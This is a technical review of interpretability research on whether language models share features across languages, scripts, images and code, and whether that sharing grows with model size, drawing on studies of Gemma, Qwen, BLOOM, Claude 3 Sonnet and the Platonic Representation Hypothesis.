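Comparing two models can't establish a trend, however accurate the measurements. Sharing might rise steadily with size, level off, or depend mostly on something else that differs between the models. Lindsey and colleagues say that sharing grows "with scale", but their discussion calls the comparison model "smaller, less capable" and links shared representations to capability. Their data can't separate the effects of size, capability and training. A stronger test would compare several sizes of model trained on the same text, which is possible with some families of open models.

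### Longer texts have more overlap

In September 2025, two of the researchers, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee, returned to the overlap score. They report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. This could have undermined the original finding, and they considered two explanations:

- Spurious activity: the score mostly reflects features that have little to do with meaning. Some might fire weakly because the model is uncertain or because the dictionary is imperfect. Others might track position in the text.
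- Fuller representation: the model builds up a richer representation of the content as it reads, and more of that representation is common to both languages.

Jermyn and Gurnee expected the fuller-representation account to be correct. To check, they measured the overlap between English paragraphs and their French translations, comparing the first sentences with the last. Sentences don't get longer on average as a paragraph goes on, so spurious activity should affect both about equally. If the model builds up a fuller representation, the last sentences should overlap more, and in most cases they did.

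They then repeated the test on unrelated English and French texts, and the first sentences tended to overlap more than the last. That also fits the fuller-representation account, because the representations of unrelated texts should grow apart as they capture more of what each text is about.

The unrelated texts are the more informative part of the test. Features that track position would make last sentences more alike regardless of meaning, but unrelated last sentences were less alike than unrelated first ones. The test is weaker evidence against the simpler explanation that longer text gives every feature more chances to fire, because comparing single sentences doesn't show how much this adds to a whole paragraph's score. Both effects could contribute to the original rise.

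The test covered only English and French, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

If both models processed the same paragraphs, text length alone doesn't explain why Haiku scored higher than the smaller model. But the gap could widen as texts get longer if sharing builds up with context and larger models make better use of context. The "more than twice" ratio would then apply to paragraphs of a certain length, and the ratio could be lower for the single sentences that many studies of small models use.

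## Whether sharing grows with size in open models

Open model families allow a better test of the size claim because their developers publish parameter counts and often release several sizes. Results so far are mixed. In Google's Gemma 3, the overlap between two ways of writing the same sentence rises steadily with size. Other studies find no consistent trend, or find that the model family matters more than the number of parameters. One finds that the middle layers of larger models are more language-specific.

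### One language in two scripts

People write Serbian about equally often in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a researcher can change a sentence's tokens without changing its words. Karne used this to compare five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The test set had 30 groups of three short sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence appeared in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne recorded the features active at the last token in three or four layers of each model, using dictionaries of 65,536 features at every size. The table shows the overlap scores between the two scripts, averaged over layers.

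| Original compared with | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gap between same and unrelated | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The gap grows by about 0.35 from the smallest model to the largest. About 58 percent of that growth comes from the falling baseline, and the rest comes from the rise in same-sentence overlap. So the larger models differ from the smaller ones mostly in having fewer features that fire on Serbian sentences regardless of content.

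This is probably partly because the smallest model doesn't know much Serbian. In Karne's comparisons within one script, English paraphrases score 0.28 higher than unrelated English sentences in both the 270M and 27B models. In Latin-script Serbian, the difference is only 0.10 in the 270M model but 0.29 in the 27B model. The 270M model separates English sentences by meaning about as well as the 27B model does, but its representations of Serbian sentences are much alike whatever the sentences are about.

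The comparison between 4B and 27B is therefore more informative. By 4B, the Serbian differences (0.26 in Latin script and 0.25 in Cyrillic) are close to the English one. From 4B to 27B, the gap in overlap between same and unrelated sentences grows by another 0.11, about two-thirds of it from higher same-sentence overlap.

The flat row for paraphrases may hide growth in sharing, even though a paraphrase in the other script is the closest thing in the table to a translation. Karne suggests that larger models are better at matching content across scripts but also more sensitive to the exact choice of words, and that the two effects cancel out. The measurements are consistent with this. Paraphrase overlap within a single script falls with size, from an average of 0.61 in the 270M model to 0.50 in the 27B model. Changing the script of a paraphrase lowers its overlap with the original by a further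 0.12 in the smallest model, but this extra drop shrinks with each step up in size and is only 0.03 at 27B.

In the 270M model, changing the script of a sentence also mattered more than rewording it. The same sentence in the other script scored 0.50, while a paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.61. In the 27B model, rewording mattered more, with scores of 0.65 for the other script and 0.50 for the paraphrase. Because this comparison doesn't depend on how one corrects for unrelated text, it is the strongest sign in the study that larger Gemma models depend less on the form of the input.

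The main limitation is that Latin and Cyrillic Serbian are the same language. None of Karne's 14 comparisons pairs an English sentence with its Serbian translation. A model could represent the two scripts more similarly without representing Serbian and English any more similarly. The study also covers one model family and only 30 groups of sentences.

### Attention heads for grammar

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) tests sharing causally using subject-verb agreement, the rule that turns "I speak" into "he speaks". It examines attention heads instead of features. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and can each move different information between tokens.

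The prompts named a verb and a pronoun and left the model to supply the verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, then copied the output of one head from the first run (the donor) into the second. They scored each head by how far this moved the model towards the donor's verb ending:

$$M(\ell,h) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

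Here $\ell$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $\Delta$ is the model's score for the donor's ending minus its score for the original one. The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If $\Delta$ is −4 in the original run, 4 in the donor run and −2 after patching, the head has a score of 0.25, so it accounts for a quarter of the difference between the two runs by itself.

Repeating this for every head gives a map of where a model handles agreement in one language. The researchers then correlated the maps for pairs of languages, ignoring whether each head helped or hindered. Among 24 languages that change the verb to match the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the same pattern of important heads. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which verb forms the prompts contrasted, and individual pairs varied much more.

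Correlations were lower between these inflecting languages and Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which don't mark agreement in the tested forms. English marks it only in the third-person singular, and in all six models its map resembled those of the inflecting languages more closely for those forms than for others. Sharing in this case seems to depend on the task the model is performing rather than on the language as a whole.

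Gidi and colleagues compared five sizes of BLOOM (from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), three of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2 on a subset of 16 languages. The similarity between languages rose with size in some model families and levelled off or barely changed in others. Accuracy on the task didn't explain the differences.

This conflicts less with Karne's result than it first seems to. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly and dropped any language with fewer than 50 such prompts. This excluded a small model's weakest languages, and so removed much of the growth in sharing that comes simply from learning a language. The remaining comparison is closer to a test of size alone, and it shows a weak trend.

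However, the method could miss some growth in sharing. A large model may spread one task over several interchangeable heads, and if different languages use different heads, the correlation will fall even though the computation is the same. Verb endings are also a narrow part of grammar. The Haiku comparison and Karne's study both concern the content of whole texts, where size could have a different effect.

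The same researchers followed BLOOM's 1.7-billion-parameter model through training, from 1,000 steps to 300,000. The similarity between languages generally increased, although the number of parameters stayed the same. It rose sharply and then levelled off for some pairs of languages, and rose gradually for others. *Crosscoding Through Time* found a matching increase in feature overlap in a smaller BLOOM model.

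Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had no consistent effect on sharing in the five pairs of models tested. This makes it slightly less likely that fine-tuning only one of the two models skewed the Haiku comparison.

### Differences between model families

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* reports very large differences in the proportion of shared features among five small models of similar size. This suggests that size is not the main influence on sharing.

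The models solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out their reasoning. The researchers kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages and trained a dictionary on each layer's recorded activations. Each dictionary allowed 128 active features per token. The shared fraction is the proportion of those 128 features that were active in both languages of a pair at matching distances from the end of the reasoning.

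| Model | Parameters | Shared fraction, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 1–17% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 11–62% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 13–51% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 87–96% |

Four of the five models have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, yet their scores range from almost no sharing to almost complete sharing. The two Qwen models are the only pair from one family. Averaged over the measured layers, their shared fraction is 27 percent in the 1.7B model and 28 percent in the 4B model.

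Some of the differences between families probably come from how much data the dictionaries were trained on. Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages, which left about 46,000 training activations per layer. The larger Qwen model solved 202, which left about 387,000 per layer. Llama's dictionaries may have been trained on too little text to find the features that its languages share.

Gemma's high score may instead come from features active in every solution. To check, the researchers swapped in feature values from a different maths problem. This disturbed Gemma's output about as much as swapping in values from the same problem in another language. They conclude that Gemma shares about 90 percent of its features regardless of the problem. The score is therefore weak evidence that Gemma represents the meaning of a problem in a common form.

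Karne's data include the same model, Gemma 3 4B, and give a much lower figure for unrelated text. An overlap score of 0.25 means that two sentences with equally many active features share about 40 percent of them. Maths solutions are more alike than random sentences, which would explain part of the difference. Scaling may also explain some of it, because the researchers trained the dictionaries on rescaled activations but ran the main swaps on unscaled ones, where a few very large values could turn on the same features every time.

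Even when a feature is active in two languages, its values may not be interchangeable. The study tested this by copying the values of shared features from one language's solution into another's and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. It isn't clear from the results whether the larger model's features are more interchangeable. The average change per shared feature was less than half as large in the 4B Qwen model as in the 1.7B one, but the swaps changed the two models' top predictions equally often, in about a quarter of cases.

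The researchers also trained a second set of dictionaries with an added objective that favored similar features for the same problem in every language. These dictionaries made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer of every model. Swaps became less disruptive at all 25 layers tested in Qwen, but more disruptive at all 16 in Gemma. Changing how the dictionaries are trained can therefore raise the similarity score without changing the model or improving how well one language's features substitute for another's.

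### Larger models and the language of the question

The most direct challenge to the size claim comes from *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. Its authors gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes of Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) and three of Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 32B). They used the logit lens to check whether each layer was closer to the answers in the question's language or to their English translations:

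$$R_\ell = \log \frac{p_\ell(\text{answers in the question's language})}{p_\ell(\text{answers in English})}$$

A positive $R_\ell$ means that layer $\ell$ is closer to the question's language. In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, the score began above zero, fell below it in the middle layers and rose again near the output. In Gemma 27B, the score was positive from layer 22 onwards. It was also positive from layer 4 in Qwen 7B and from layer 40 in Qwen 32B.

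The change doesn't happen at a fixed size, since Qwen's 7B model is in the second group and Gemma's 9B model is in the first. A plot of the activations for 50 translated questions showed a similar contrast within Gemma. In the 9B model, most languages were close together from layer 18 to layer 38. In the 27B model, they were only partly aligned from layer 14 to layer 26, and then formed separate clusters.

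The researchers argue that this has a drawback. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the answer choices for the same questions in two languages, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 0.28 on a reading test covering 122 languages and 0.42 on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Larger models were more accurate, but their consistency improved little relative to their size and accuracy. In one caption, the researchers make the stronger claim that the larger models' predictions are less consistent.

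They also measured transfer, the proportion of questions answered correctly in one language that the model also answered correctly in another. For Qwen 3B, this was 60 percent on the reading test. The model's average accuracy was 52 percent, so its transfer would have been 52 percent even if its correct answers in different languages were unrelated. Transfer will tend to rise with accuracy for the same reason, which makes it a poor guide to whether larger models share more.

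The harm from leaving the common space seems to shrink with size, at least on some tasks. On the reading test, languages with a higher $R_\ell$ had lower consistency in Qwen 3B, but the correlation weakened from −0.4 in that model to −0.2 in the 7B model and zero in the 32B model. On the common-sense test, it was about −0.9 at all three sizes, although that test has only 10 languages. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language.

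To test the idea by intervention, researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations on English questions and on their translations, then added this difference while the model answered in the other language. Shifting Gemma 2B's activations towards English made its answers more accurate and more consistent with its English answers. The larger models benefited less. With Qwen 32B, the shift could improve consistency but reduce accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. This fits the claim that large models depend less on an English-like representation, but a model that already answers most questions correctly also has less room to improve.

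These findings don't necessarily contradict a rise in shared features. The logit lens shows which words an activation is closest to, but an activation can contain several kinds of information at once. Suppose a middle layer has a shared feature for smallness and another feature indicating that the answer should be in French. The nearest word could well be "petit", even though the meaning is stored in the same way as in English. The antonym circuit in Haiku combines shared content with a separate language signal in this way. If larger models add the language signal earlier, the logit lens would show more French words in their middle layers, even though the models share just as much of the meaning across languages.

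A strong language signal could also explain the clusters in the activation plots, because it pushes all French sentences in one direction and all Chinese sentences in another, even if the features for their content are identical. The consistency results are harder to explain this way. If larger models used the same features to work out an answer in every language, their answers should become more similar across languages, but the reported gains are small. A feature-by-feature comparison on the same questions could settle the matter, but the study didn't include one.

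### Better performance without more sharing

Larger models are clearly better at languages with little training text, but this doesn't necessarily mean they share more features across languages. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, measured the improvement with 30,000 school maths questions in 15 languages. They generated the questions from 100 templates, each translated into every language, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison.

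They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how several factors affected the chance of a correct answer. Model size had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about six, which would raise accuracy from 50 percent to about 86 percent. A similar increase in the amount of web text available in a language roughly doubled the odds. By this estimate, a 32B model working in Marathi performs about as well as a 10B model working in English.

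The gap between languages was also smaller in larger models. The same increase in web text multiplied the odds by about 2.8 for a model one standard deviation smaller than average, but by only about 1.6 for a model one standard deviation larger.

More sharing would explain this, because a model that solves problems with features shared across languages needs less Marathi text to become good at Marathi maths. But a large model might also learn more from the same Marathi text and store it in features specific to Marathi. Accuracy is consistent with both explanations, and Enevoldsen and colleagues didn't examine activations.

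One of their results fits poorly with the first explanation. Languages whose grammar differs more from English were harder for the models, and this disadvantage was about the same at every size. If larger models succeeded by representing all languages more alike, one might expect distance from English to affect them less. The evidence is indirect, though, because languages far from English also tend to need more tokens for the same text, and the analysis can't fully separate the two effects.

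*Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports the cross-lingual transfer gap, a measure of how much performance is lost between languages, for three of the Gemma models that Karne studied. On another multilingual set of maths problems, the gap was 13.4 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, 7.9 for the 12B model and 4.1 for the 27B model. Karne's same-sentence overlap rose from 0.57 to 0.65 over the same three sizes. The two trends agree, but almost any measure that improves with size would show the same pattern across three models.

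A small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly overall. In the same evaluation, Gemma 4 E2B had a gap of 5.0 points, much smaller than Gemma 3 4B's, but its average accuracy in the target languages was 13 percent, compared with 73 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

### What else changes with size

Even within one family, larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than parameter count. The amount of training text matters, and so does its mix of languages, especially when comparing families. Enevoldsen and colleagues found an average gap between English and other languages of about 7 points in EuroLLM, whose training text was half English, and about 42 points in OLMo 2, whose training text was 90 percent English.

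Some small models are also trained by distillation, which means they learn to imitate the predictions of a larger model instead of learning only from text. Google used distillation for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 but not for the 27B version. Only the 27B version's middle layers leaned towards the language of the question, so the training method could be part of the reason. Qwen 2.5 shows a similar split, which would need another explanation.

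Larger models usually also have more layers. If a model needs several layers to convert words into a common form and several more to convert them back, a shallow model may have few layers left for a shared stage in between. Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models, which had no distinct shared middle, may be an example. Depth also affects the measurement. Karne averaged three or four layers per model, and choosing different layers could raise or lower one size's score relative to another's.

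No choice of dictionary width is neutral when comparing models of different sizes. Karne's fixed width may explain some of the rise in same-sentence scores, but it can't easily explain the falling baseline, because a coarser dictionary should make unrelated sentences look more alike.

The maths study instead used dictionaries with four features for each dimension of a model's residual stream, so larger models had larger dictionaries, but it kept the number of active features at 128. That is 1.6 percent of the dictionary in Qwen3 1.7B and 1.25 percent in Qwen3 4B. Two texts that activate a smaller part of a dictionary will share fewer features by chance, so a constant shared fraction could hide a small increase in real sharing.

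## Features that respond to one concept in text, images and code

Images and code differ from English prose far more than French does, so a feature that responds to the same concept in prose, images and code is better evidence that a model represents meaning separately from form. Anthropic found such features in a large commercial model. It is less clear whether this sharing grows with model size, because most of the evidence comes from studies of a single model size or from comparisons between separately trained models.

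### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the largest of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds most strongly to references to the bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions. To test it across languages, they gave Sonnet the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary.

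The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so its training did not reward finding directions that also work for pictures. The overlap therefore probably comes from Sonnet itself, which seems to use the same direction for the bridge in text and images.

A feature's activity on a picture has to be compared with a baseline, as with translations, because some features fire strongly on many pictures regardless of what they show. Templeton and colleagues therefore excluded features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next two respond to places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth responds to landmarks and nature trails.

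The feature also affects what Sonnet writes. When the researchers set the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found an earlier example of this kind of sharing in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. It had some neurons that each responded to one concept in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". All of these were pictures, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to both pictures and ordinary text.

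A feature dictionary trained only on text can show that some features also respond to pictures. But it would miss most features that respond only to pictures, such as one for a particular texture, so it can't show what fraction of a model's picture features also respond to text.

### Testing a feature for code errors

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a feature that seemed to respond to errors in code was abstract, tracking the presence of an error whatever form the error took:

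1. They gave Sonnet a short Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature fired on the misspelling.
2. They made the same mistake in two other programming languages, C and Scheme. The feature fired again, so it isn't specific to Python.
3. They put "rihgt" in an English sentence giving street directions. The feature stayed inactive, so it doesn't detect typos in general.
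4. They tried code that divided by zero and code that passed an invalid input to a function. The feature fired on both, so it isn't limited to typos in code either.

Steering then showed that the feature influences the model's output. When the researchers set the feature to three times its highest normal activity, Sonnet reported an error in a program that had none. When they set it to a large negative value on the misspelled program, Sonnet gave the result the program would have produced without the mistake. With a slightly different prompt, Sonnet rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

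The English sentence is important to the test because a feature that fires on nearly everything would pass the other three steps. Still, the test used only a few hand-picked examples. Templeton and colleagues suspect that Sonnet has many other features for particular kinds of error, so this feature may miss some errors.

They also found little evidence that abstract code features are common. Features they picked for firing on Python transferred to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error feature was their only concrete example of a feature that spans many programming languages.

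Another feature tracks what a function does rather than what it is called. It fires on the name of any function that adds two numbers. If a function only calls a second function, the feature fires when the second one adds but not when it multiplies. When the researchers raised this feature to five times its normal maximum, Sonnet gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

Some features respond both to discussions of a thing and to instances of it. One fires on text about security vulnerabilities and on code that contains them, even though the two may share few words. It also fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. When the researchers strengthened this feature, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw.

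A related feature fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. These aren't software backdoors, so the feature seems to represent something broader, closer to covert access or surveillance.

### The missing small model

Anthropic's earlier study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), applied sparse autoencoders to a single-layer model. The features it found included one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Others predicted a broad class of words in a general context, such as biology nouns after "the" in a biology text. Templeton and colleagues describe these features as reflecting very shallow knowledge of the world.

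A feature for Arabic script responds to the form of a text, while the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to its subject. The two models differ in almost every other way as well as in size, so size may not explain this contrast. A one-layer model has very little opportunity to combine word fragments into concepts, however many parameters it has. It also can't have features that respond to pictures if it accepts only text.

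The dictionaries differ as well, and a wider dictionary has features for rarer concepts. In Sonnet, a dictionary with N working features had about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept whose frequency in the training text was roughly 1/N. If the same rule holds elsewhere, a dictionary with 16,000 working features will usually lack a feature for anything much rarer than one word in 16,000. It would have no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the model represented the bridge in the same way in every language. Even Sonnet's widest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

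*Scaling Monosemanticity* found these features in a large model but did not compare it with a matched smaller one, so it does not show whether they become more common with size. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on the same text and images, then comparing the fraction of features that respond to both.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues propose that shared representations are a general property of models that handle several kinds of data. Their semantic hub hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from separate areas for sight, hearing and other senses. In a language model, the hub would be a common space in the middle layers.

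The basic test extends the earlier comparison between English and Chinese sentences to other kinds of data. For example, the model's middle layers should represent a picture of a dog more like the caption "a dog on a beach" than like "a bowl of soup".

When arithmetic expressions in digits are compared with expressions in English words, exact translations such as "5+3" and "five plus three" have the most similar activations, as one would expect if the model simply represents "5" and "five" alike. But the activations for "5+3" are also more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, which suggests that the activations carry information about the result.

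Another experiment paired English sentences with a logical notation that records who did what to whom. To rule out an effect of shared words, the researchers swapped the names in the notation, so that Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake instead of the reverse. The correct notation was still more similar to the sentence than the swapped version was. BLOOM did little better than chance on this test, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the ability may depend on a model's capacity. But BLOOM was about the same size as the other models and differed from them in its training data and architecture, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

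The evidence for code is weaker. The researchers couldn't find pairs of programs and English descriptions that matched closely enough for the similarity test, so they relied on the logit lens. At commas in Python lists, representations in the middle layers of Llama 2 were closer to the word "and" than to the program's next token. This suggests that the model treats a Python list somewhat like a list in English, but the evidence covers only one narrow pattern.

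Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs and their captions in LLaVA and Chameleon, two models with about 7 billion parameters. They also tested 1,000 recordings with labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, a model that accepts audio. In both cases, the models' representations of matching pairs were more similar than those of mismatched pairs. Wu and colleagues point out that training didn't directly reward this similarity in the two picture models. That is more convincing for Chameleon, because LLaVA receives its pictures through CLIP's image encoder, which was trained to match pictures with captions.

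To test whether the models use the shared space, they then changed the models' activations with vectors taken from English words. The table gives the highest success rate in each experiment.

| Input | Change | Intended result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lower the next number by one, using English number words | "4=1+3" becomes "4=1+2+1" | Over 90% of 846 expressions |
| Python code | Add the direction from "end" to "start" | `range(end)` becomes `range(0, end)` | 67% of 159 function calls |
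| Pictures of two colours | Replace one colour, using English colour words | The model names the new colour and the unchanged one | Over 80% of 48 cases |

The arithmetic result is especially informative because the model added "+1" to make the equation correct, rather than only outputting the number that the researchers had inserted. The insertion must therefore have affected its calculation. The picture experiment has a similar safeguard, because if the inserted word had simply made the model more likely to say "red", it might have called both colours red.

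Researchers played a model animal sounds and asked it whether each animal was a mammal. Adding the direction for a non-mammal's name made the model less likely to answer yes to the sound of a mammal, and the reverse also worked. Steering Spanish and Chinese text with English sentiment words worked about as well as using words in those languages.

These experiments show that one model can use information from English words while processing other kinds of data, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of model size. Wu and colleagues remark that trends in 70-billion-parameter models were highly similar to those in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions. However, those trends come from a test of which language's words the middle layers most resemble. The test doesn't cover pictures, sound or code, and two models could follow the same trend while differing in how many of their features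 are shared across languages and kinds of data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A better-known hypothesis does predict that larger models converge more. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different data, including different kinds of data, are converging on the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and text are like different shadows of one reality, so models that learn enough from either should come to represent the same thing.

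Researchers have compared how models represent colours. They can estimate how related two colours are from how often the colours appear near each other in pictures, or from how often their names appear near each other in text. Both methods produce roughly the same arrangement of colours, and it resembles how people perceive them.

This is a claim about separate models. A language model that has never processed a picture can't have a feature that fires on one, but it may still arrange concepts in the same way as a vision model. To measure this, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the 10 most similar pictures according to a vision model and the 10 most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The alignment score is

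$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ is the number of neighbours (10 in this case), and $N_k(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of item $i$. A score of 1 means that the two models always choose the same neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better aligned more closely with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. The highest score was only about 0.16, so on average fewer than 2 of the 10 neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or a sign that the models represent the world quite differently.

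Part of the gap is probably unavoidable, because pictures and text carry different information. A short caption can't describe everything in a photograph, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech. In the study, more detailed captions increased alignment, which fits this explanation.

The main chart plots alignment against how well each model predicts text, not its number of parameters, so the result links alignment more directly to capability than to size.

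Some later work supports the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that separately trained vision and language models come to represent meaning in similar ways, and that these shared representations also reflect subtle distinctions in human judgments. Other researchers have questioned how much of the apparent convergence comes from the measurement method.

### Chance similarity and broad categories

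Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models can appear more alike without being so:

- Width: larger models have longer activation vectors. With a fixed number of examples, many similarity measures give higher scores to longer vectors even when the two models are unrelated.
- Depth: researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. A 24-layer vision model and a 12-layer language model give 288 comparisons, while a 48-layer language model gives 1,152. More comparisons mean more chances of a high score by luck.

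To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeated the measurement many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of examples, but measures based on nearest neighbours still showed significant agreement between vision and language models.

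*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using a measure of overall similarity. Trained models scored 0.61, but models with random parameters scored 0.86. A high raw score can therefore come from the models' similar architecture rather than from training, so a baseline is needed to interpret it.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) exposed a different weakness in the nearest-neighbour score by adding more examples. If a collection contains only a few captioned pictures of cars, those cars will be another car's nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model, because nothing else is close. With thousands of cars, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model are cars whose captions mention the same make. Both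 models still group cars together, but they differ on which cars are most similar.

A vision model called DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 pairs, but only 0.008 with 15 million. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop, because two vision models or two language models still scored at least 0.35 in the same kind of test.

Koepke and colleagues found that alignment stayed stable as the collection grew when they always used the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours. The original setting of 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so it mostly measures agreement about broad categories.

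The trend with model strength also depends on how many neighbours the researchers compared. With a million pairs, more capable language models no longer had higher alignment when the researchers compared 10 neighbours, but the trend returned when they compared the nearest 1 percent. They also found that alignment levelled off in recent language models that did well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, even in the original setting.

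More detailed captions did not raise agreement between vision and language models to the level found between vision models. On a collection of labelled photographs, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. It was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models on a measure that mainly reflects broad categories, but only 51 to 58 percent on a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities between pictures.

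In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue that poor captions partly explain why the trend weakened. They tested 21 language models, including recent ones, and correlated each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with its alignment to a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with careful, detailed descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length.

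Alignment also correlated with performance on school science questions, but not significantly with performance on maths problems. Learning that penguins live in cold places may help a language model arrange captions the way a vision model arranges photographs, while learning algebra probably won't.

With better captions, the best alignment between separately trained vision and language models was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. The vision-language score was higher than the score for CLIP's picture and text representations, even though CLIP had learned to match the two. Herbst and colleagues obtained this result with 10 neighbours and 1,024 pairs, so it doesn't contradict the finding that agreement breaks down at finer detail.

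Together, these studies support a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which more capable language models tend to represent broad categories more like vision models do, provided the captions are informative. That similarity could help a model trained on both text and pictures develop a shared feature for cars. It gives less reason to expect shared features for finer distinctions, such as the angle of a car in a photograph.

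### Moving a concept between models

Similarity scores can't show whether one model could use another's representation. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by moving concepts between models. For each word $t$, they calculated the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to output that word:

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

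Here $u_t$ is the word's vector in the model's output matrix. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Unlike the logit lens, this method accounts for what the later layers do.

Two models may arrange these word directions similarly but use different coordinates, like two copies of a map turned to different angles. Murphy and Brostow therefore fitted a rotation on 1,446 words to line up the two sets of directions, then used it to transfer words they had left out.

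In one test, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only on text. They rotated it and added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog in Qwen3-VL-2B, which accepts images. Qwen then reported an elephant. The effect appeared only in the part of the picture where they had added the direction, so they hadn't simply made the model more likely to output "elephant" regardless of the input.

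Qwen had learned from pictures and text together, which could have given its picture representations a language-like structure. To check, the researchers repeated the test on image classifiers that had never processed text. Rotated directions from a language model raised the score of the intended category above almost all others, even for categories the researchers hadn't used to fit the rotation. Directions from the classifiers also steered the language model. But the classifiers had learned from labels that people chose, so language may have influenced which categories they separate.

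A successful transfer means that concepts relate to one another in similar ways in both models, and that those relationships affect what both models do. It doesn't mean that the models use the same features, because fitting a rotation requires a list of matching words.

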